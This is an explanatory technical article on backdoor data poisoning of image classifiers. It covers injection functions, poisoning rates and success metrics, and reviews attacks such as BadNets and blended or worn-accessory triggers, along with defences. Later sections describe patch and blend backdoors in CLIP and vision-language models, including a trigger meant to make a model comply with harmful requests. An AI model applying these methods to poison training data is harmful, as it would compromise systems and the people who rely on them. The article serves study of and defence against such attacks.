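# How backdoor triggers are put into poisoned inputs: patches, superimposed patterns, filters and random artifacts

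## What an injection function is

A backdoor attack hides a behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. In the most commonly studied version, called data poisoning, the attacker puts a small number of altered examples into the training data. Ordinary training then produces the backdoor without the attacker modifying the model directly.

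The attacker makes those altered examples with an injection function, a rule that takes a clean input and returns the same input with the trigger added. The function may stamp a small square into the corner of a photograph, blend a faint second picture into the whole image, change its colours or warp it slightly. The choice of function affects how noticeable the trigger is, how many poisoned images the attacker needs, and which detection methods might work.

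The first demonstrations on deep neural networks date from 2017. Two injection functions from that year are still the standard test cases: the stamped patch of the BadNets attack and the blended image from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017). *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers tested against these two more often than any others.

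### How poisoning plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is an array of numbers between 0 and 255, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue). The classifier uses this array to compute a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's parameters, which are set during training. Developers collect images with their correct labels and choose a loss, a number that is large when the scores don't match the correct label. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the total loss over the training set. Afterwards, the developers measure accuracy on test images not used in training.

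Nothing in this procedure checks why an image has its label. Any feature that helps to predict the label is useful for lowering the loss, and a backdoor attack supplies such a feature on purpose:

1. The attacker picks a target label, the output that every triggered image should receive, and chooses some images to poison.
2. The attacker applies the injection function to each of them.
3. The attacker gives these images the target label, or uses images that have that label already.
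4. The victim trains on the clean and poisoned images together, in the usual way.
5. Once the model is in use, the attacker applies the injection function to a new image and submits it.

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the fourth step as the loss over the clean images plus the loss over the poisoned ones. Suppose the poisoned images show cats, trucks and ships, all labelled "bird" and with the same yellow square in one corner. The square is the only thing the images have in common, so the model can easily lower the poisoned loss by relying on it. Doing so barely raises the clean loss, because the clean images contain no such square. The model therefore learns what Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, describe as a strong correlation between the trigger and the attacker's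 label.

Researchers put poisoned images into the training set in different ways. Chen and colleagues added them to the clean data. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, replaced images from the target class with poisoned ones, so that class sizes stayed the same. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) allows for both. The strength of the trigger can also differ between the second step and the fifth, because an attacker may prefer a faint trigger in training images, which somebody might inspect, and a strong one at test time.

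### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned. Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% were the most common values in the defence literature. Some authors calculate it as a share of the target class alone, which gives a much higher rate for the same attack. In a five-class set of flower photographs, Truong and colleagues replaced 10% of the daisies (71 of 710 images), which was only 1.8% of the whole set.

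The difference between the poisoned share of the whole training set and the poisoned share of one class matters most when there are many classes. Chen and colleagues reported success rates above 90% with around 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of about 600,000, which is less than 0.01%. But the set covers 1,283 people, so an average person has fewer than 500 images, and 50 poisoned ones make up roughly a tenth of an average class. The share within the class is the more informative figure because Chen and colleagues drew the same number of images per person in every pass of training. The attack still needs little poisoned data, but the first percentage makes that sound more surprising than it is.

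Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants it to stay unchanged, since a drop would arouse suspicion. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the unpoisoned model reached 97.83%, and the models with a backdoor triggered by glasses reached between 97.50% and 98.00%. A developer who looks only at clean accuracy cannot tell the poisoned models from the unpoisoned one.

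The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model gives the target label. Guo and colleagues leave images of the target class out of this test because, if the target label is "bird", a triggered picture of a bird labeled "bird" is not evidence of a backdoor. With ten classes of equal size, an accurate model with no backdoor would score close to 10% if such pictures counted. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over the test set without this exclusion, so low success rates from different papers are not always comparable. Some triggers also work only on images from one class. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) calls these source-specific, and a success rate for them means little unless the test images come from that class.

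Chen and colleagues added two safeguards. They counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, and they repeated the test with a wrong key, such as a different pair of glasses from the one in the poisoned images. The wrong key never produced the target label, even when they dropped the probability threshold. This is evidence that the model had linked the label to one particular pattern, not to glasses in general.

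### Changing the labels or leaving them correct

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes images from other classes, inserts the trigger and gives them the target label. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it enters the training set labeled as a speed-limit sign. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker inserts the trigger into images that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels. Label-flip poisoning, as Cinà and colleagues call it, has no injection function because the attacker changes only the labels and inserts no trigger.

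Dirty labels are more effective than clean ones but easier to catch, because anyone who looks through the training set can see that a stop sign has been labeled as a speed-limit sign. Guo and colleagues therefore consider dirty-label poisoning realistic against an outside trainer mainly when the poisoned share is very small. It is impossible when someone else assigns the labels, such as when an attacker leaves images on the web for others to collect and annotate.

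Clean labels pass such an inspection, but the model learns less about the trigger from them. A triggered picture of a bird with the label "bird" already contains a bird, so the model can reach a low loss without using the trigger. This is probably why some clean-label attacks also alter the image in other ways. Abbasi and colleagues cite work by Turner, Tsipras and Madry, who modified the pictures with adversarial perturbations or a generative model.

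Class size sets a second limit on clean-label attacks, which poison only images of the target class. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, has 100 equal classes, so such an attack can poison at most 1% of the set. Abad and colleagues ran into this limit when they compared attacks at equal poisoning rates. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, they could not match the rates of the dirty-label attacks even by poisoning a whole class. They also found that most defence papers test only against dirty-label attacks, so a good published detection rate may not carry over to clean-label poisoning.

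### The difference from an adversarial example

Inputs containing backdoor triggers resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change that makes a model err. To make an adversarial example, the attacker takes an honestly trained model and computes a change that exploits its existing weaknesses. A backdoor attacker can instead choose almost any pattern before training, and the model learns to respond to that pattern during training.

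Chen and colleagues compare their backdoor with the work of Sharif and colleagues, who fooled face-recognition systems with printed glasses frames. Those frames were adversarial examples and had to be designed specially for each wearer. Chen and colleagues instead used pictures of ordinary glasses from the internet, and anybody who knew which pair to wear could use the backdoor.

A universal adversarial perturbation closely resembles a trigger because it is one fixed change that misleads a model on many different images. Guo and colleagues describe an attack by Zhong and co-workers that computes such a perturbation on a substitute model and then inserts it into training images as the trigger. This is a backdoor attack because it poisons the training set, regardless of how the pattern was produced.

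### The definition and the common form

Chen and colleagues define a pattern-injection function as a map Π that takes a key pattern k and a clean input x and returns a new input:

Π(k, x) = x′

The key pattern is a fixed image or signal. It need not be a valid input itself. For example, it can be a pair of glasses on a transparent background, which is not a photograph of a face. The attack is powerful because the clean input can be any image, so one key works on everybody's photograph. Chen and colleagues also studied a narrower backdoor in which the key is a single photograph and the poisoned images are copies of it with slight random noise. That backdoor works for only one face and does not insert a pattern into arbitrary images.

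Later authors often treat the key as part of the function. For example, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a trigger as a function from inputs to inputs and gives blending as an example.

A single formula covers patches, blends and everything between them:

x′ = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ k

Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask m is an array with a 1 at each pixel that the trigger may change and a 0 everywhere else. The blend ratio α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the key pattern k. Where m is 0, x′ = x, so the pixel doesn't change. Where m is 1, x′ = (1 − α)x + αk, a weighted average of the old pixel and the key. For example, if the old pixel is 200, the key is 50 and α is 0.2, the new pixel is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170.

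With α = 1 and a mask that covers only a small area, the key completely replaces the original pixels there, producing a patch such as a sticker or an opaque pair of glasses. With m = 1 at every pixel and α below 1, the key shows faintly through the whole image, producing a blend. Chen and colleagues also used the intermediate case, semi-transparent glasses that cover only part of the face, and noted that their other two functions are special cases of it.

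Readers who go to the original papers should watch the symbols, because the same letter often stands for different things.

| Work | Injection function | Mask | Blend ratio | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | pattern-injection function Π | a set R(k) of pixels that stay unchanged | α | number of images, n |
| Truong and colleagues | general formula without a name | 1 = pixel stays unchanged | α | λ for the target class, p for the whole set |
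| Guo and colleagues | poisoning function P | 1 = pixel may change | λ | α for the whole set, β for one class |
| Abbasi and colleagues | trigger application operator T | part of the trigger's parameters, τ | part of τ | ρ |

### Residuals, additive triggers and transformations

The residual is the poisoned input minus the clean input, pixel by pixel. For the common form it works out as

x′ − x = αm ⊙ (k − x)

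The clean image x appears on the right-hand side, so two images that carry the same key pattern have different residuals. For example, a dark key changes bright pixels a lot but dark pixels very little. Blending also multiplies the contrast of the clean image by 1 − α. No pixel value can change by more than 255α, which is 51 when α is 0.2.

An additive trigger does without the averaging. The attacker adds a fixed signal v to the image:

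x′ = clip(x + v)

Clipping sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. A blend doesn't need clipping, because a weighted average of two valid values is always within that range. The residual of an additive trigger is the same v for every image, except at pixels where clipping changes the result. For example, if v adds 20 to a pixel with a value of 245, the result is clipped to 255 and the residual there is only 10. The perturbation in Zhong and co-workers' attack has this additive form.

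Other injection functions, such as colour filters and geometric warps, have no key pattern and instead transform the image, x′ = F(x). Guo and colleagues describe a warp by Nguyen and Tran that shifts pixels slightly, using the same field of displacements for every image. The residual still varies from image to image, because the shift leaves a patch of even sky looking the same but noticeably changes the outline of a roof against it.

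These forms overlap. A filter that darkens an image by 10% has the same effect as blending it with an all-black key at α = 0.1. Some functions satisfy Chen and colleagues' definition but fit neither the common form nor the additive one. Guo and colleagues give an example from Li and co-workers, who overwrite the last binary digit of each pixel value with a hidden pattern. This function has a key, but it doesn't average the key with the image or add it, and it changes each value by at most 1.

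### Four questions about any injection function

The families overlap, so their names are a poor guide to what a defender would face. A defender learns more by asking which pixels the function changes, how strongly it changes them, whether the residual is the same for every image, and whether the attacker must control the training as well as the data.

A trigger can change anywhere from a handful of pixels to all of them. One trigger in Truong and colleagues' experiments was a black square of 22 by 22 pixels, which covers just under 1% of a 224 by 224 image. Whole-image triggers, such as blends and filters, change nearly every pixel. The extent of the change determines, among other things, whether the trigger can exist outside a computer. A person can put on glasses in front of a camera, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that altering the entire image at that moment may not be feasible.

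Strength is harder to compare, since the same blend ratio can be invisible with one pattern and obvious with another. Truong and colleagues looked for the highest ratio they could use before the alteration became completely apparent, and settled on 0.5 for one whole-image pattern and 0.1 for another. Only nine of the 183 papers in Abad and colleagues' review reported any result on how stealthy the attack was.

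An additive trigger leaves almost the same residual in every image, while a patch or a blend repeats the key but leaves a residual that varies with the image. Truong and colleagues' general formula also allows a pattern that varies at random from image to image or depends on the image. With an input-dependent trigger, the function computes the pattern separately for each input, so there may be no common pattern for a defender to find. A constant residual alone is of limited help to a defender, who normally lacks the clean original to subtract from the poisoned image. Truong and colleagues, however, left the clean originals in the training set under their true labels, where a search for near-duplicates could in principle find them.

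The remaining question concerns the attacker's access. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who contributes a few images and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Guo and colleagues call such access partial control, and contrast it with full control, in which the attacker carries out the training, typically because a customer has outsourced it. With full control the attacker can also change the loss or the training procedure to suit the trigger. A high success rate under those conditions does not show that the same injection function would work through poisoned data alone. (*TED++* (2025) lists a further category, attackers who modify the model itself, which does not depend on data poisoning.)

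The attacker's access also determines what a defender can examine. If the attacker only supplied data, the people who train the model have the poisoned images and can search them. If the attacker did the training, the customer can examine only the finished model and the inputs that arrive once it is in use. Cinà and colleagues note that even a customer who provided a clean training set will never learn which images the attacker actually used.

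## Visible patches and worn accessories

A patch trigger overwrites a fixed set of pixels with fixed values. It is the common form with a small mask and a blend ratio of 1:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ k

A black square sets every pixel it covers to 0, whether the original value was 200 or 30. The residuals, meaning the differences between the poisoned and original pixels, vary, but the network receives the same value each time. *BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) stamps a black square of 12 by 12 pixels into the upper-left corner of its images. The square covers about 0.1% of an image of 384 by 384 pixels.

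Networks learn patches easily, partly because the pattern is constant. A convolutional network, the usual image classifier when this research began, slides small arrays of weights called filters across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A fixed patch produces the same sums every time, so one filter with suitable weights can be enough to detect it. Recognising a bird is much harder because birds differ in pose, colour and background. Dirty-label poisoning makes the patch even easier to learn, because nothing else in the poisoned images explains their label.

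### BadNets on handwritten digits

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied backdoors in networks that a customer pays someone else to train. They began with a simple design in which one network classifies the image, another detects the trigger, and a final part overrides the classification if the trigger is present. A customer who specified the architecture would notice the extra parts, so the researchers asked whether adding poisoned images to the training set could produce the same behavior in the original network by changing only its weights.

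They tested this on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their unpoisoned network classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom-right corner. They checked that this corner is always dark in the clean images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

In the single-target version of the attack, the trigger makes the network label one digit as another. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 pairs of source and target digits. With the single-pixel trigger, the networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the worst case was 1s meant to be labeled as 5s. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the baseline, and for some pairs it was slightly below. Each backdoor targets one source digit, so the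 figures do not show how the same pixel would affect the other nine.

In the all-to-all version, the trigger makes the network label each digit as the next one up, so a 3 is classified as a 4. The average error was 0.56% on triggered images. On clean images it was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the baseline. This is in some ways the more impressive result, because the label depends on the digit as well as the trigger, so the network still has to recognise the digit.

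The attack succeeded when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set. Larger shares lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to change training settings, such as the step size, to make the training error converge, so those results don't come from poisoned data alone.

### BadNets on traffic signs

The next experiment used 8,612 images of American traffic signs and a detection network that finds the signs in a street scene and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The dataset records where each sign is but not its angle, so Gu and colleagues could scale the trigger to the sign but couldn't tilt it to match. Unlike the corner pixel on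 MNIST, these patches vary in size and position from image to image.

The attacker wanted triggered stop signs to come out as speed-limit signs. All values in the table are percentages.

| Trigger | Triggered stop signs labeled as speed-limit signs | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline network) | – | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Yellow square | 90.3 | 89.3 | 82.9 |
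| Bomb | 94.2 | 87.1 | 76.3 |
| Flower | 93.7 | 90.2 | 84.7 |

Gu and colleagues describe the average clean accuracy as comparable to the baseline, and conclude that the poisoned networks would pass a validation test. The averages support this, especially for the square and the flower. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell with all three triggers, and by 12 points with the bomb. A customer who compared accuracy on each class with that of an honestly trained network might have become suspicious.

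A sticker also hides part of the sign, which can cause errors even without a backdoor. In a separate test with the yellow square, the attacker wanted the network to give triggered signs any wrong label. The unpoisoned network still classified 82.0% of the triggered signs correctly, compared with 1.3% for the poisoned one, so covering part of the sign caused far fewer errors than the backdoor did.

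Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned network labeled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that a real piece of paper can trigger a backdoor trained on images with digitally inserted squares.

The first layer of the poisoned MNIST networks appeared to contain filters dedicated to recognising the trigger. The first layer of the traffic-sign network showed no such filters. The paper's explanation is that the signs, and therefore the triggers, appear at many scales and angles, so the network may build up its trigger detector over several layers. Its last convolutional layer did contain three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. A defender who inspected only the first layer could therefore have missed the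 backdoor in the traffic-sign network.

This backdoor also partly survived retraining for another task. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of the American network and retrained the remaining layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. For a Swedish network built from an American one without the backdoor, the same trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

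### The accessory function

A Post-it note needs a surface to stick to. For face recognition, Chen and colleagues wanted a patch that a person could wear. Their accessory function takes a picture of the accessory as the key pattern k and treats its transparent region, R(k), separately:

Π(k, x)ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ if pixel (i, j) is outside R(k)

Π(k, x)ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ if pixel (i, j) is inside R(k)

For a pair of sunglasses, R(k) is the part of the image outside the frame and lenses. The original face is kept in R(k), and the glasses replace the rest. This is the same formula as for a patch, with a mask shaped like the accessory. The same function produces both the poisoned training images and the triggered test images, so the glasses are not made fainter for training.

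Chen and colleagues tried black-framed reading glasses and purple sunglasses, each in several sizes. With either kind in medium size, 57 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate of around 90%, and more poisoned images raised it further. They then repeated the attack on VGG-Face, where the victim trains only the last layer on the poisoned set and the other layers have already been trained on clean faces. The features learned from clean data made the attack harder but did not prevent it. With the medium purple sunglasses, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate of 86.30%, and 230 gave 93.13%.

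The size of the covered area seems to matter too. The clearest figures are for blended accessories, which are semi-transparent in the training images and opaque at test time. With 57 poisoned images, the medium and large purple sunglasses exceeded 90%, while the large black-framed glasses reached only 7.25%. The black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned images to do as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. This is plausible, but the glasses also differ in colour and shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of area.

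They also tested real glasses. Five friends wore a pair of red-framed reading glasses and a pair of black sunglasses, and the researchers photographed each person from five angles in each pair, taking 50 photographs in total. To test one person in one of the pairs, they added the 20 photographs of the other four people wearing that pair to the training set, along with up to 180 digitally edited images. The training set therefore contained no images of the tested person's face.

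With the blended accessory and the real sunglasses, two of the five people reached 100% success after 40 poisoned images, while the others remained below 100% even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, but after 80 poisoned images all five people reached at least 20%. With five photographs per person, 20% means that at least one angle worked, and somebody standing in front of a camera can try several. Some photographs worked even though they showed little more than the side of the glasses. The opaque accessory function did better than the blended one and needed fewer poisoned images. The experiment shows that worn triggers are possible, but with only five people and two pairs of glasses, it provides little evidence of how reliable they are.

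### Which worn objects work

Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They recruited ten volunteers and took 3,205 photographs indoors and outdoors, 2,670 of them showing a volunteer with one of seven objects. The main experiments involved no digital editing. The attacker simply puts the target person's label on photographs of people wearing the object.

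The researchers started from three networks already trained on faces (VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50) and retrained only the last layers. Poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training set. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over different target people. The last column comes from a harder test in which the attacker could supply photographs for only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset, and the target was one of the other 65.

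| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | VGG16, attacker supplies 10 of 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 | 96 | 98 | 85 |
| Sunglasses | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99 | 95 | 99 | 97 |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99 | 95 | 99 | 99 |
| White tape | 98 | 81 | 95 | 68 |
| Bandana | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Clip-on earrings | 69 | 85 | 58 | – |

Earrings clearly failed as a trigger. Their 85% success rate on DenseNet is misleading, because clean accuracy on that network fell to 63%, and a customer would be unlikely to accept such a model. White tape worked on VGG16 and ResNet50 but was weaker on DenseNet, and its success rate dropped to 68% when the attacker had photographs of only a few of the people. The other objects did well throughout, but on DenseNet, clean accuracy fell from 100% to between 90% and 94% with every successful object except the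 sunglasses.

Wenger and colleagues traced the failure of the earrings to their location. Size was an unlikely cause, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network showed that it relied on facial features even when earrings were present. The researchers then moved the objects digitally. With earrings placed on the face, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered the success rate from 99% to 81%, and moving a bandana off the face lowered it from 98% to 72%.

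A trigger does not always have to cover the object being classified. The single pixel in Gu and colleagues' experiment lay in an empty corner, away from the digit, and worked almost perfectly. The results probably differ because Gu and colleagues trained all layers on the poisoned data, while Wenger and colleagues kept most layers from networks that had learned to concentrate on faces. The restriction to the face may therefore apply mainly to networks adapted from an existing model, which are common because adapting a model takes much less computation than training one from scratch.

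The attack still worked when the test photographs were blurred, compressed or noisy, especially with the sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects. Wenger and colleagues also found that the attacker doesn't need to photograph anybody, because networks trained on faces with digitally inserted sunglasses or bandanas responded about equally well to people wearing real ones. Chen and colleagues, however, had needed both real and edited photographs for their blended glasses. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, including that Chen and colleagues used faint glasses in training and poisoned a much smaller share of the images.

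### Patches in recent vision models

Researchers still use simple patches as a standard test. For example, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) includes a test with a fixed 30-by-30-pixel patch of random noise at the upper left of the image. But results on newer kinds of models vary far more than the early experiments suggest.

Patches are very effective against CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with their captions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2022 attack by Carlini and Terzis, who needed to poison only 0.01% of the training pairs, or 300 in a dataset of three million. The attacker stamps the patch on an image and replaces its caption with one that names the target, such as "a photo of a" followed by the target word. CLIP training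 often uses unchecked images from the web, so the low rate is a practical concern. However, Huang and colleagues found that the poisoned images stand out because they have unusually few close neighbours in the trained network's internal representations. Their detector can search a dataset of millions of images in about 15 minutes on four graphics processors.

Vision-language models, which write replies to an image and a text prompt, were much less sensitive to patches. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a poisoning rate of about 1%. A patch meant to make the model refuse to answer succeeded in 0% of cases on LLaVA and 5.2% on Qwen. A patch meant to make the model add a chosen phrase to its answer never worked on either. The highest success rate, 37.2%, came from a jailbreak test on Qwen, in which the patch was meant to make the model comply with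 harmful requests. But the same poisoned model complied with 15.4% of such requests without the patch.

*BackdoorVLM* attributes the general weakness of image triggers to the models' reliance on text, but that cannot be the full explanation, because a picture blended over the whole image succeeded in 97.3% of the refusal tests on LLaVA at the same poisoning rate. The patch's small size may also contribute. A higher poisoning rate might help, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* uses 10% by default.

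Te Lintelo and colleagues found that attack success depended heavily on the poisoning rate. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which cut an image into small tiles and use a router to send each tile to only some parts of the network. On one such model, V-MoE, the black corner square had a success rate of 1.6% when they poisoned 0.05% of the training set, 63.6% at 0.1% and 98.4% at 5%.

Te Lintelo and colleagues attribute the failure at low rates to V-MoE's router, which discards half of the tiles and may discard the one that contains the square. When they divided the image into 16 large tiles instead of 576 small ones, success at the 0.1% rate rose from 63.6% to 81.5%. This supports their explanation, because a large tile is more likely to contain both the square and something that the router keeps. Other results fit the explanation less well. At the lowest of those three rates, the square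 succeeded 82.5% of the time on E³, which keeps only 30% of the tiles, but 15.6% of the time on ViMoE, which discards none. The researchers trained these models on different datasets, so discarded tiles are probably only one of several causes.

### The traces a patch leaves

A digitally stamped patch is visible to anyone who looks closely. A bright yellow square on hundreds of unrelated photographs looks suspicious, and in a dirty-label attack the wrong label is a second clue. A single bright pixel is easier to miss, and in a dataset of millions of images, no person will ever review most of them.

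The change also lies in one small region. If a defender covers that region, the image loses its trigger but keeps most of its normal content, so the model should predict the correct label again. Saliency-based detectors use this by looking for small areas with an unusually strong influence on the prediction. Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion, searches for a small change that would make the trained model assign any input to one label.

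Finally, the patch is identical across samples. All images with the same black square match exactly in that block of 144 pixels, which photographs of different scenes almost never do. An attacker can make this repetition harder to detect by placing the patch at random positions, though its content still repeats. Scaling the patch to fit the object, as Gu and colleagues did with their traffic signs, makes detection harder still because the pixel values then vary too. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many classical defences work against reusable patches but are less effective when the trigger differs for each input.

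Worn accessories leave much weaker traces. A photograph of a person in sunglasses looks normal, and only the wrong name shows that it is poisoned. The object still covers one region, but its pixels change with the lighting, the angle and the wearer. Wenger and colleagues tested four defences against the six objects that had worked as triggers, and all four did poorly. Neural Cleanse detected 60% of the models with the dot stickers, 30% of those with white tape and 10% of those with sunglasses, but none with tattoos or a bandana. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers in the network's internal responses to the training images, found only about 40% of the poisoned photographs. Removing those photographs and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%.

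The researchers' main explanation is that real objects activate many of the same neurons as ordinary faces, so the poisoned photographs don't form a separate group. The high poisoning rate may also have contributed. When 25% of a ten-person training set is poisoned, roughly three-quarters of the photographs with the target person's label are poisoned, so a search for outliers within that label is likely to work poorly. A more realistic attack, with fewer poisoned photographs, might be easier for these methods to detect.

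*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a more specialised method for identifying the object that activates a backdoor, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, from the trained network. The method's five best guesses included the correct object in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

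## Blended images and weak superimposed signals

A patch changes a few pixels a great deal, so people can see it and defenders can cover it. An attacker can reduce both problems by changing every pixel slightly instead. The best-known way to do this is the blended injection of Chen and colleagues, which mixes the clean image x with a key pattern k:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

Blending is the common form with a mask of 1 at every pixel. For example, if a pixel has a value of 100 in the photograph and 200 in the key, a blend ratio of 0.02 gives 0.02 × 200 + 0.98 × 100 = 102, and a ratio of 0.2 gives 120. Hardly anybody would notice the first change. The second is also hard to see in a single pixel, but if the key is a recognisable picture, its outlines will show.

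Ordinary photographs differ from one another by far more than two levels out of 255, so it may seem surprising that a network can learn such a faint pattern. It can do so by adding up weak evidence from the whole image. Imagine a filter that multiplies each pixel by the key's deviation from its own average at that point and then sums the results. The key's contributions to the sum are all positive, so they accumulate. The contributions of an unrelated photograph are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so they largely cancel out. If all pixel values varied independently and the key had the same contrast as the photograph, the key's contribution would exceed the typical contribution of the photograph by a factor of

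α√N / (1 − α)

where N is the number of values in the image. Chen and colleagues' main network used colour images of 47 by 55 pixels, so N was 7,755. The factor is then about 1.8 at a ratio of 0.02 and 22 at a ratio of 0.2. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, which makes a smooth key harder to pick out than this, and a network's filters are not designed for the purpose. The calculation does show why a pattern can be too faint to see and still be learnable, and why a moderate increase in the ratio makes such a difference.

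### A cartoon blended into faces

Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon as the key. They blended it into randomly chosen photographs of faces, labelled the results as a randomly chosen target person, and added them to the training set. They then blended the cartoon into other photographs and counted how often the network identified them as the target person. The table gives their results in percent. The unpoisoned network had a clean accuracy of 97.83%.

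| Blend ratio in training | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Attack success, test ratio 0.1 | Attack success, test ratio 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 115 | 97.26 | 37.26 | 83.00 |
| 0.02 | 230 | 97.19 | 48.03 | 91.79 |
| 0.02 | 577 | 97.13 | 92.96 | 99.89 |
| 0.02 | 1,154 | 95.59 | 94.01 | 99.92 |
| 0.05 | 115 | 97.73 | 24.20 | 75.44 |
| 0.05 | 230 | 97.62 | 58.67 | 95.70 |
| 0.05 | 577 | 97.61 | 83.69 | 99.61 |
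| 0.05 | 1,154 | 97.22 | 94.19 | 99.99 |

With 115 poisoned training images blended at a ratio of 0.02, the attack succeeded 83.00% of the time when the test images had a ratio of 0.2. Blending changed no pixel in those training images by more than about 5 levels. Using more poisoned images or a higher test ratio raised the success rate in every setting.

Raising the training ratio helped less clearly. With 115 images, the fainter cartoon worked better at both test ratios, but with 230 images it worked worse at both. Chen and colleagues report one result for each setting, so chance may explain some of these differences.

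The fainter cartoon reduced clean accuracy more. With 1,154 images at a ratio of 0.02, accuracy fell by 2.24 percentage points, compared with 0.61 points at a ratio of 0.05. The test set contained 10 photographs of each of 1,283 people, so the larger fall means about 287 additional errors, nearly all on photographs of people other than the target. A likely reason is that a photograph with a 2% cartoon in it is almost the same as a clean one, so a network that learns to separate the two will sometimes get clean photographs wrong.

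The attack was harder on VGG-Face, which had already learned its features from clean faces. With training and test ratios of 0.05 and 0.2, the attack needed 1,154 images to reach 92.70%, while 230 were enough for 95.70% on the network trained from scratch. However, Chen and colleagues found that clean pretraining made their other key, a random pattern, easier to learn, so it does not protect against blends in general.

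### Weak in training, strong at test time

In all of these experiments, the cartoon was fainter in the training images than in the test images. People may inspect training images, while test images often only have to fool the model.

The network responds to the stronger version because of how its first layer works. Each filter there computes a weighted sum of pixel values. If the filter's weights are w, its sum for a blended image is

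w · x′ = (1 − α) w · x + α w · k

Raising the ratio from 0.02 to 0.2 multiplies the key's part of the sum by ten and reduces the photograph's part from 98% to 80% of its original strength. Later layers are not linear, so a stronger trigger isn't guaranteed to work better, but in practice it did. When Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned networks the key pattern alone, equivalent to a test ratio of 1, the networks always returned the target label.

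For the blended accessory, Chen and colleagues used a ratio of 0.2 in training and 1 at test time. If a patch of skin has a pixel value of 180 and the lens of a pair of sunglasses has a value of 60, the pixel in the training image becomes 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 180 = 156, which looks like a slight shadow. In the test image it is 60, as it would be if the person were wearing the glasses. The trigger is therefore hard to see in the training data, but an attacker can still use it by wearing the glasses in front of a camera.

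Fainter glasses require more poisoned images, most clearly on VGG-Face. With opaque purple sunglasses of medium size, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate of 86.30%. With the same sunglasses blended at a ratio of 0.2, five times as many images (577) gave 85.44%, and 1,154 images gave 95.12%. The shape of the glasses also mattered. On the network trained from scratch, 115 images with faint black-framed glasses of medium size gave a success rate of only 22.13%, but with 577 images, all the glasses tested exceeded 90%.

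Chen and colleagues also checked whether a simple search for outliers would find the poisoned images. They computed the average of all training images and removed the 5% that were furthest from it. This removed none of the images with blended glasses. The formula for blending suggests why such a search has little chance. If μ is the average image, then

x′ − μ = (1 − α)(x − μ) + α(k − μ)

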